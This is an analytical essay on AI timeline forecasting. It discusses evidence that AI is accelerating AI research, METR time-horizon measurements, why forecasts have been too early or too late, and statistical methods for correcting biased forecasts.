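Progress comes from more computation and better algorithms, so if AI doubles the overall rate by improving only the algorithms, their progress must more than double. At Epoch's growth rates, for example, computation grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and algorithms improve 3-fold, or 0.48. Doubling the total of about 1.03 without faster growth in computation requires algorithms to contribute 1.51, a little over three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

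Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If experiments and labor matter equally, labor must speed up four to nine times, the square of the desired gain. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so each new one takes more work. Cotra roughly estimates that AI may be multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers by ten. The company's staff informally estimate about 12.

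Kokotajlo's August assumptions implied that programmers would be working about 2.5 times as fast by November. Cotra's figure applies to all research labor, which the group thought AI had been speeding up less than coding, so if she is right, the August figure was too low by at least a factor of four. The employees whose estimates the group had discounted would then have been closer to the truth. But her figure is very uncertain and depends on METR's.

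The reading itself could have been wrong, since the model had given it such a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1.7-fold speedup a 4 percent chance, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the speedup is real as if it isn't. The odds rise from 4:96 to 40:96, which is still only about a 29 percent chance. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong. They examined several possible reasons but reached no strong conclusion about which was responsible.

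They then forecast the arrival of AI able to replace the best human researchers in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
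| Extend the growth in how much speedup each gain in ability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use the August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date, but its obvious weakness is that the date comes from runs the group had recently thought extreme. Fewer than one run in 25 reached the required speedup under the August assumptions. The date is later if the runs must also have had only a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs than in most that reach 1.7. The other methods depend less directly on METR's estimate, though most use information from Anthropic.

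In August even Kokotajlo gave only a 50 percent chance of such AI before 2029. By November the group also put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. These forecasts assume that developers and governments do not deliberately slow AI down.

### Doubts about the estimate

Some skeptics accept that Anthropic has sped up but doubt that AI is the main cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, which is separate from the computation used for experiments.

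Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If only labor increases, it must rise 5.3-fold to make progress 2.5 times as fast. If research compute rises by the same factor as labor, each needs to rise only 2.5-fold. By Tadepalli's estimate, this correction reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. AI would then account for at most a 1.4-fold speedup, and the group's August model would look much less mistaken.

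In this account, AI still contributes indirectly, because it is the reason for buying the extra compute. But whether a speedup comes from software or from added compute matters for a forecast, because software can spread through a company in weeks, while speedups that each require more chips depend on chip supply and investors' money.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) questioned the acceleration. The commenter redrew METR's graph without its trend lines and found that another pattern also fit well, in which scores jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-time jump does not predict further jumps, so a forecaster who mistakes it for part of the trend will expect too much progress. The commenter agreed that METR had ruled out a jump with no change of pace afterward.

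*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still explain the data with a single jump. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. However, the commenter suspected that two of the unreleased models were earlier or later versions of public ones. If so, they add less evidence than two independent models would.

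New training methods might also explain part of the faster pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so they cannot easily explain all of the later change. But their effect does show that AI progress can accelerate without AI doing the research.

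These objections concern whether progress will keep accelerating, which the November forecasts depend on. None of them implies that progress has been slower than forecasters expected before 2026.

### How other forecasters changed their minds

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project also underestimated the speedup. Greenblatt, whose slower estimates had influenced Kokotajlo, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In the spring, Benjamin Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether a recent burst of progress had come from AI making Anthropic's researchers far more productive, but he thought other explanations more plausible.

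Todd had also published an article in March 2025 arguing for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Critics accused it of repeating company hype. When Todd reviewed it in October 2026, its main claim had held up, since all four methods it expected to drive progress were still working. But its figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, which extended existing trends, were too low. Todd also found that readers would have done well to expect anything the heads of AI companies promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

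After METR's report, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that its AI, Claude, would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Because these forecasters were reacting to the same evidence from one company, their agreement does little to confirm that the evidence is right.

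Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, about six weeks before his article, it published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup. Forecasters who changed their minds only in November had therefore overlooked or discounted that estimate. The criticism applies less to the August model, which came out before the estimate.

Anthropic itself may have been slow to recognize the change. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe,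 but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model was among the first to include AI's contribution to AI research, responded more cautiously. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon automate that research fully, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without additional chips. He thought a doubling of speed with no obvious shortage of computing power ruled out the view that such a shortage would stop the acceleration at the start. He thought a shortage could still stop it later, which he had always considered more plausible.

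## Why the two records seem to disagree

Forecasters expected fusion power and large robotaxi fleets too early, but they underestimated how fast AI's benchmark scores would rise. These records conflict less than they seem to. They often measure different things, and the choice of which forecasts to grade can make forecasters look biased. Dozens of errors may also come from only a few surprises.

### The radiology prediction

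Most of the forecasts that proved too late were about what AI could do, while many that proved too early were about how widely people would use a technology. At a Toronto conference in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, made a prediction that concerned both capability and use. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within five years, or ten at most. He added that people should stop training new radiologists.

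Gans, an economist who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on what AI would be able to do, but his advice also depended on many things outside his field.

The advice turned out to be wrong. According to Imaging Technology News (2024), the number of radiologists enrolled to treat patients under Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, rose 17.3 percent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The ACR, the American radiologists' professional association, notes that the number of scans grew even faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* must count radiologists differently, since it gives only 28,700 jobs in 2025, but it also projects growth, to 29,600 by 2035. Radiology residencies often take five or six years, so a doctor who ignored Hinton's advice and started one in 2016 would have finished around 2021 or 2022 and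 had little trouble finding work.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives several reasons radiologists stayed busy. Reading scans is only part of their job, since they also advise other doctors and some perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a reading only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI tools have also made scans cheaper and faster, which increased demand, and caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Hospitals also need technicians to take the scans, and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than a labor market of its size normally would.

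Hinton's five-year date was too early for the task as well as the job, at least on hard cases, although people often say that AI mastered the task and the job survived anyway. In September 2025 the best general-purpose model correctly diagnosed about 30 percent of the cases in a deliberately difficult test called RadLE, compared with 83 percent for radiologists. Two months later Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51 percent, above the trainees' 45 percent (Singh, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

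By mid-2026, the most accurate models had nearly caught up with radiologists on a new version of the test, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Radiologists still led on the test's main measure, which subtracts points for confident mistakes. They scored 989 out of a possible 2,000 points, while the best model scored 758.

A specialized system has done better on a more routine exam. Harrison.ai tested its own model on mock versions of a British qualifying exam for radiologists, and Axis Imaging News reports a median score of 86.5, against an average pass mark of 73.2. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that none of the general-purpose models in the comparison passed any of the 16 exam papers.

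Hinton's outer limit of ten years therefore looks close to right for accuracy at reading images, but demand for radiologists has not begun to fall. He has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now thinks he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

### More code than software

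Even when AI is good at a task, much of the benefit can disappear before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and recorded the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

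| Stage of production | Output with AI tools ÷ output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The figures combine the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone. Lines of code exaggerate the benefit, because AI agents tend to write wordier code than people do. Commits rose 180 percent and releases rose 30 percent, but this comparison is also slightly unfair, because agents that work alone can add commits but cannot publish releases. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140 percent.

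Demirer and his colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to publish. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. The higher the elasticity, the more easily code can take the place of human work, and at zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work.

A simplified version of their model shows how limiting an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 is. Suppose a product needs code, c, and human review, h, and the two are equally important at the start. Output is then (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3). With both at 1, output is 1. Tripling the code alone raises output to 1.24, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26.

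The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that more new apps had appeared since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

A forecaster who expected software output to grow as fast as coding would therefore have been much too early. But this gap could close quickly. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that some of the bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that people do only because AI isn't yet good at them. A forecaster who assumes that releases will keep growing slowly for many years could be omitting an accelerant. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the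 code AI developers use in their research.

Revenue is the main counterexample. It depends on people using AI, yet at the end of 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was nearly double what the AI Digest forecasters had predicted. This is compatible with the GitHub results, because customers pay for a coding tool whether or not the code becomes a product. Revenue can therefore grow as soon as AI is useful for one step of development, even if the slowest step still limits releases.

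The difference between ability and use explains much of the disagreement. It fits the Metaculus questions, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but not economic indicators, and self-driving cars, whose first limited services were much closer to schedule than the large fleets. But it doesn't explain why Hinton's forecast about reading scans was too early, or why forecasts of revenue and solar power were too late.

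### How grading creates a bias

Unbiased forecasters can look biased if someone grades only some of their forecasts. Suppose that forecasters predict when various milestones will arrive, and that each prediction is year 5, 10 or 15, with equal probability. Each milestone also arrives in year 5, 10 or 15 with equal probability, regardless of the prediction. This gives nine equally likely combinations:

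| | Arrives in year 5 | Arrives in year 10 | Arrives in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted for year 5** | Right | Too early | Too early |
| **Predicted for year 10** | Too late | Right | Too early |
| **Predicted for year 15** | Too late | Too late | Right |

Three combinations are too early and three are too late, so these forecasters have no bias. Suppose an auditor at the end of year 10 lists every forecast whose predicted date has passed. The list contains the top two rows of the table, where too-early errors outnumber too-late errors by 3 to 1 and the average signed error is +2.5 years.

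Another auditor lists every milestone that AI has already reached, which gives the left two columns. In this list, forecasts that were too late outnumber those that were too early by 3 to 1, and the average error is −2.5 years. The two auditors studied the same forecasters at the same time and reached opposite conclusions. If no forecast could miss by more than five years, both ratios would fall to 2 to 1, so better forecasters would reduce the problem but not remove it.

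An auditor can avoid this problem by including every forecast whose predicted date has passed or whose milestone has arrived. This leaves out only the bottom right corner, where neither has happened, and the errors balance again.

When forecasters are more realistic than those in the table, a list of reached milestones is more misleading than a list of predictions that have come due. The forecasters in the table know nothing, so a forecast of year 5 is probably too early. Suppose instead that they all sensibly predict year 10 for milestones that are equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 15. In year 10, the list of predictions that have come due contains equal numbers of forecasts that were too early and too late. The list of reached milestones contains only the ones that arrived in year 5, so every forecast on it looks too late.

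This weakens some of the evidence that AI forecasts are too late. Graders could score the mathematical olympiad forecasts in July 2025 only because AI had already reached the gold-medal standard. If it had failed that summer, a forecast of 2035 could not yet have been scored. The same applies to the 2016 survey's mathematics milestones that AI reached decades early, and to the Metaculus date questions in Dillon's 2021 review.

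The timing of an audit is a weaker explanation for the worst failures in the other direction. Half of the forecasts in the table that have come due were right or too late, meaning that the milestone had arrived by the predicted date. The same was true of only 11 percent of the cultured meat predictions that had come due.

Another problem with famous failures is that people choose them because they failed. Hinton's remark about radiologists would get little attention today if hospitals had stopped hiring them.

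Selection does not explain the errors in the Hypermind contest. Its questions had fixed dates, so they all resolved whether progress was fast or slow. The same is true of the 2022 tournament's questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Accounting for selection therefore removes much of the evidence from lists of milestones and famous failures, but not the evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores.

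### Many errors, few surprises

A different weakness of benchmark forecasts is that one unexpectedly good model can cause errors on many benchmarks at once. If the errors of n forecasts all correlate with one another by r, the forecasts carry about as much information about the average error as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3, 40 forecasts carry about as much information as 3 independent ones (40 ÷ 12.7). Adding more questions of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

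Suppose AI beats the median forecast on 30 of those 40 benchmarks. If the results were independent, unbiased forecasters would do this badly or worse only about one time in 900. But if the results reflect just three independent surprises, the chance that all three would be toward faster progress is one in eight. The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and the true one could be much lower or higher.

The benchmark history suggests that there were few surprises: Minerva's methods in 2022, reasoning models from 2024 and, if METR's estimate is right, AI's own contribution to research in 2026. These were not fully independent, because each built on the last.

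The record of forecasts that were too early also contains fewer independent cases than it first appears to. The companies that promised self-driving cars in the 2010s all struggled with rare situations, so their failures may count as only one or two cases. Several of the early fusion forecasts came from the same US government agency, which was forecasting the results of its own program.

This explanation makes us much less confident that either record shows a general bias, though it doesn't change the size or direction of any error. If there were really six independent surprises, three in each direction, that is the split we would expect from unbiased forecasters.

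### Dependent measurements and replaced benchmarks

The measurements of AI progress overlap too. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected public data on 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026, to check whether the data could support forecasts with specific dates. Of the 71 main quantitative measurements, 52 came from METR's work on time horizons.

Costa calculated an effective number of sources by squaring each source's share of the measurements, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. METR's share is 73 percent, which gives 0.536 when squared. The other sources bring the total to 0.542, so the effective number is about 1.85. Although the collection has 16 sources, it is slightly more concentrated than one split equally between two. If METR's tasks are unlike most real work, most of these measurements will have the same fault.

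Costa chose the 62 systems for a particular analysis rather than at random, so these percentages describe that collection and not all research on AI progress. The percentages also reflect who made the measurements, not how many breakthroughs raised the scores. Still, anyone who grades several forecasts against METR's data relies on the same set of tasks each time.

The tests also change, because researchers replace a benchmark with a harder one once AI systems solve most of it. A forecast about the old test may then have no clear answer on the new one. Costa examined seven systems that METR measured with both the old and new versions of its time horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were 1.2 times as large on the new version, so a system with twice the time horizon of another on the old test would have about 2.3 times the horizon on the new one.

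That is enough to affect a forecaster's score. If time horizons double every six months on the old test, they would double about every five months on the new one for the same AI systems. An accurate forecast based on the old test would then seem too late. The result is uncertain because it comes from only seven systems, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no difference to a doubling time of 4.3 months.

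The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of test. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, differences between systems were about 1.3 times as large on the new exam. On a logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, the differences were almost the same size on both exams. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10 percent difference between an old and a new test would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both, assuming they varied as much as the existing ones.

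Raw percentages can also make forecasters underestimate progress on new tests. Suppose that each generation of AI multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 20. Starting from 5 percent, scores would rise to 51 percent, then 95 percent, then 99.8 percent. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the earliest scores would probably underestimate later progress, and one who did the same when the score reached 95 percent would overestimate it. Researchers ask forecasters more questions about new benchmarks than about nearly solved ones, which leave little to predict, so a collection of these questions will contain more opportunities to underestimate progress.

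This is a real forecasting mistake, but a large error in a score can correspond to a small error in time. The error on MATH was large in both score and time, since AI solved half the problems about three years sooner than the Hypermind forecasters expected. Changing tests cannot explain that error, because the benchmark stayed the same.

### The remaining disagreement

The clearest remaining conflict is in the 2022 tournament, where the same superforecasters expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much in clean hydrogen and carbon capture. The auditor's choice of which forecasts to grade cannot explain this difference, because the questions had fixed dates.

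The distinction between ability and use explains only part of the difference. The amount of carbon dioxide captured depends on how many plants companies build, so it partly measures use. The cost of making hydrogen comes closer to measuring how good the technology is, and the forecasters were too optimistic about that cost too.

Even this evidence is weak. The three benchmark results probably share a cause, and the two climate results may share another. If so, the five results amount to two surprises, one in each direction, and unbiased forecasters would see that half the time.

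## How to correct a forecast for either bias

Some past forecasts were too early and others too late, so someone who suspects an AI timeline is biased has to work out which way to move it and how far. The available methods can give very different answers for the same forecast.

### Multiplying by a typical overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg's method for correcting the schedules of large projects is a formal version of Kahneman's outside view. The planner collects similar past projects and divides the time each one took by the time its planners predicted. Multiplying the new estimate by the median ratio gives a schedule the project has about an even chance of meeting. A planner who wants an 80 percent chance uses the ratio that 80 percent of the past projects stayed below.

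The calculation is easy, but the result depends on which past cases the planner chooses. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach some milestone in five years:

| Past forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio | The five-year forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' theses, on average | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.64 | 8.2 years |
| Kahneman's textbook | 2 years | 8 years | 4.0 | 20 years |
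| Fusion breakeven, predicted in 1967 | 10 or 11 years | 55 years | 5.2 | 26 years |
| 244 gigawatts of solar power | 21 years | 7 years | 0.33 | 1.7 years |
| Erdil's remark about olympiad gold | 5 years | 1.7 years | 0.33 | 1.7 years |

Comparing AI with thesis writing moves the forecast date about three years later, and comparing it with the olympiad moves it about three years earlier. Most of these comparisons use a single case, and a proper reference class needs many more. But adding cases would not show which way to correct the forecast, because dozens of construction projects would still imply a later date and dozens of benchmark forecasts an earlier one.

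The thesis and olympiad results average 4.9 years, which is almost the original forecast. But a forecaster who finds both comparisons plausible should now expect AI to arrive either much sooner or much later than that, which is a reason to widen the distribution even if the median stays the same.

The ratio also has to come from forecasts that people made in the same way as the forecast being corrected. In Buehler and colleagues' computer assignment, for example, observers forecast 8.5 days and the work took 6.8. Multiplying the observers' forecast by the students' ratio of 1.24 would have raised it to 10.5 days and more than doubled its error.

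Projects that never finish have no overrun to measure, but a planner who leaves them out will make too small a correction. Of the textbook teams that Fox recalled, 40 percent gave up. If the remaining teams' times were evenly spread between seven and ten years, the median successful team took 8.5 years, but it took 9.5 years for half of all the teams to finish.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

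Forecasters can also ignore the predicted dates and extend a measured trend, which already reflects past delays and accelerants. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how hard the work is, not how long the AI spends on it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on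 about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, the best AI systems had time horizons of about 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If we round 50 minutes up to an hour, another 20 months of growth at that rate would give a time horizon of about 7 hours (2^(20/7) hours) by November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

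The extrapolation was therefore too low, and a forecast based on it would have been too late. Part of the problem was the choice of period. In August 2025 Redwood Research calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and 2025, which give much higher projections from the same starting point:

| Period that sets the growth rate | Doubling time | Projection for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 7 hours |
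| 2024 | 185 days | 10 hours |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 23 hours |
| METR's estimate in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 47 hours |

In 2025, nobody could have used the last row, and it would have been too high anyway. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

The 2025 rate comes closest, but Redwood Research did not assume that it would last. It expected a doubling every 170 days over the next two years, which gives about 15 hours by November 2026 when starting from GPT-5. Relying on the most recent data is risky because there is so little of it. METR's first report suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported this. The same article predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, a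 form of training by trial and error. METR's November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

Forecasters can also overreact to a single new measurement. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra adjusted this up to a median of 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the 95 percent confidence interval for METR's estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original median, although it used different tasks.

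### Comparing old and new time horizons

METR's older test had few long tasks, and from May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 50-minute and 27-hour figures therefore come from different tests, and a forecaster who draws a line between them assumes that both tests use the same scale.

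Even a single test may not have a consistent scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of the older tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder than tasks that take them 2 minutes. An AI system would therefore need much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The scale was fairly even outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern, so future doublings could be much easier or harder than past ones.

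The growth rate seems more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error equals 1.2 doublings and would move a forecast by about four months at the current rate or eight months at the old one. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

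### How long a time horizon is enough?

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster must also decide what time horizon the milestone requires. The remaining wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(required time horizon ÷ current time horizon). Starting from 27 hours in November 2026:

| Required time horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
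|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI needs to qualify as an Automated Coder. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, measured at 80 percent reliability. At his doubling time of four months, this change alone moves the Automated Coder's arrival about six months earlier. The AI Futures Project has said it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough, which is one reason it now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

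An AI with a long time horizon may still be too unreliable to take over some shorter tasks. METR (2026) points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Doubling the time horizon also does not double the amount of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

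Automatically scored tasks may also overstate how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the time horizon on real work is 1/33 as long but grows at the same rate, it is about five doublings behind, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam thinks it is growing more slowly, in which case the delay will keep increasing.

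That comparison is rough because Naam estimated the time horizons from Epoch's index of benchmark scores instead of taking them directly from METR, and used little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. But METR's own tests also found weaknesses in work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

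A trend also doesn't show when it will end. METR fits an exponential curve because growth has not slowed, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same, and small differences in the data would change the estimate of its ceiling greatly. An exponential curve also assumes that the growth rate stays constant, so a forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development even more would have to add that separately.

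### Using a pace ratio

A forecaster can correct a detailed scenario by dividing the time it gives for each milestone by the scenario's pace ratio. The original estimate of this ratio for *AI 2027* was 0.65, which would move a milestone from 24 months after the scenario begins to about 37. In August 2026 its authors gave a range that topped out at 0.9, which would move the same milestone to about 27 months.

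Kokotajlo used this method in August. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after the scenario's publication. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, full automation would take 2.33 years and happen in mid-2027. At 60 percent, it would happen in early 2028.

The forecaster has to stretch the whole scenario, not just the part still to come. In the 24-month example, ten months at a ratio of 0.65 produce only 6.5 months of the scenario's progress. At the same ratio, the remaining 17.5 months of progress will take another 27 months, for a total of 37. A forecaster who divides only the 14 months left on the calendar by 0.65 will get a total of about 32 months, because this wrongly assumes the scenario has been on schedule so far.

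The method assumes that the ratio stays constant, but Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect it to. When they graded their *AI 2027* scenario in February, they calculated that at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected slower growth in training computation and in the number of human researchers.

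By November the main surprise was that AI's estimated contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. If progress runs at 0.65 times the scenario's pace for a year and then at 1.3 times, the 24-month milestone arrives after 24.5 months, whereas extrapolating from the first year would have given 37. Early ratios of actual to predicted progress are especially likely to mislead when a scenario puts most of the progress near the end, as *AI 2027* does.

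### Widening the distribution

A forecaster who is unsure which bias is larger can widen the distribution without moving its median. A lognormal distribution, which has a long late tail, is convenient for this. The 10th percentile is the median divided by e^(1.28 × spread), and the 90th is the median multiplied by the same amount. The table compares two ways of changing a forecast with a median of 5 years and a spread of 0.5:

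| | Original | Spread raised to 0.9 | All dates multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Median | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 90th percentile | 9.5 years | 15.8 years | 14.2 years |
| Chance of arrival within 2 years | 3% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Chance of waiting more than 10 years | 8% | 22% | 28% |

The two corrections give nearly the same late dates but different early ones. Widening gives arrival within two years almost 40 times the probability that multiplying does, which matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to prepare now.

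Widening the distribution also increases the average wait, from 5.7 years to 7.5, because the late tail grows by more years than the early one. A forecaster who believes that surprises cause delays on average may therefore only need to widen the distribution, without moving the median later.

Forecasters can use their past accuracy to decide how much to widen a forecast. If someone's 80 percent intervals have contained the true answer only half the time, raising the spread from 0.5 to 0.9 is about right. Dillon's review of Metaculus found worse overconfidence than that, but it covered only 16 numerical questions, which is too few for a precise correction.

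When the right spread is uncertain, widening a forecast too much is safer than widening it too little. The logarithmic score measures how much probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Using a spread of 0.5 when the right one is 0.9 lowers the average score by 0.53 points, while using 0.9 when the right one is 0.5 lowers it by only 0.24.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that forecasters should use wide distributions, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. A narrow forecast implies that the people who disagree are very unlikely to be right, although many of them have evidence and experience that the forecaster lacks.

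Many of the forecasters also have wide distributions. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually every intellectual task, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would do so by then. His 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thought a policymaker would learn more from hearing that Kokotajlo had "no idea when it will happen" than from hearing "4 years," which most people would take to mean three to five.

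Ord's own median forecast for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord defines this as AI that would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours.

One way to follow Ord's advice is to combine several people's distributions. Ord suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be reasonable. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively. If each had used a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.8 around their median, Cotra's 80 percent interval would have run from about 5 to 36 years. An equal mixture of all three would have had nearly the same median as hers, but its 80 percent interval would have run from 2.5 to 64 years.

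Disagreement among forecasters is useful evidence of uncertainty, but combining their forecasts cannot remove a bias they all share. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated benchmark scores, so a mixture of their forecasts would have been too low, though it would have given more probability to the actual results than the superforecasters did.

### Separating capability, use and deliberate slowdown

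Some disagreements about timelines disappear when forecasters say exactly what they are predicting. The AI Futures Project did not specify until August 2026 that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Before then, its supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for one, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none.

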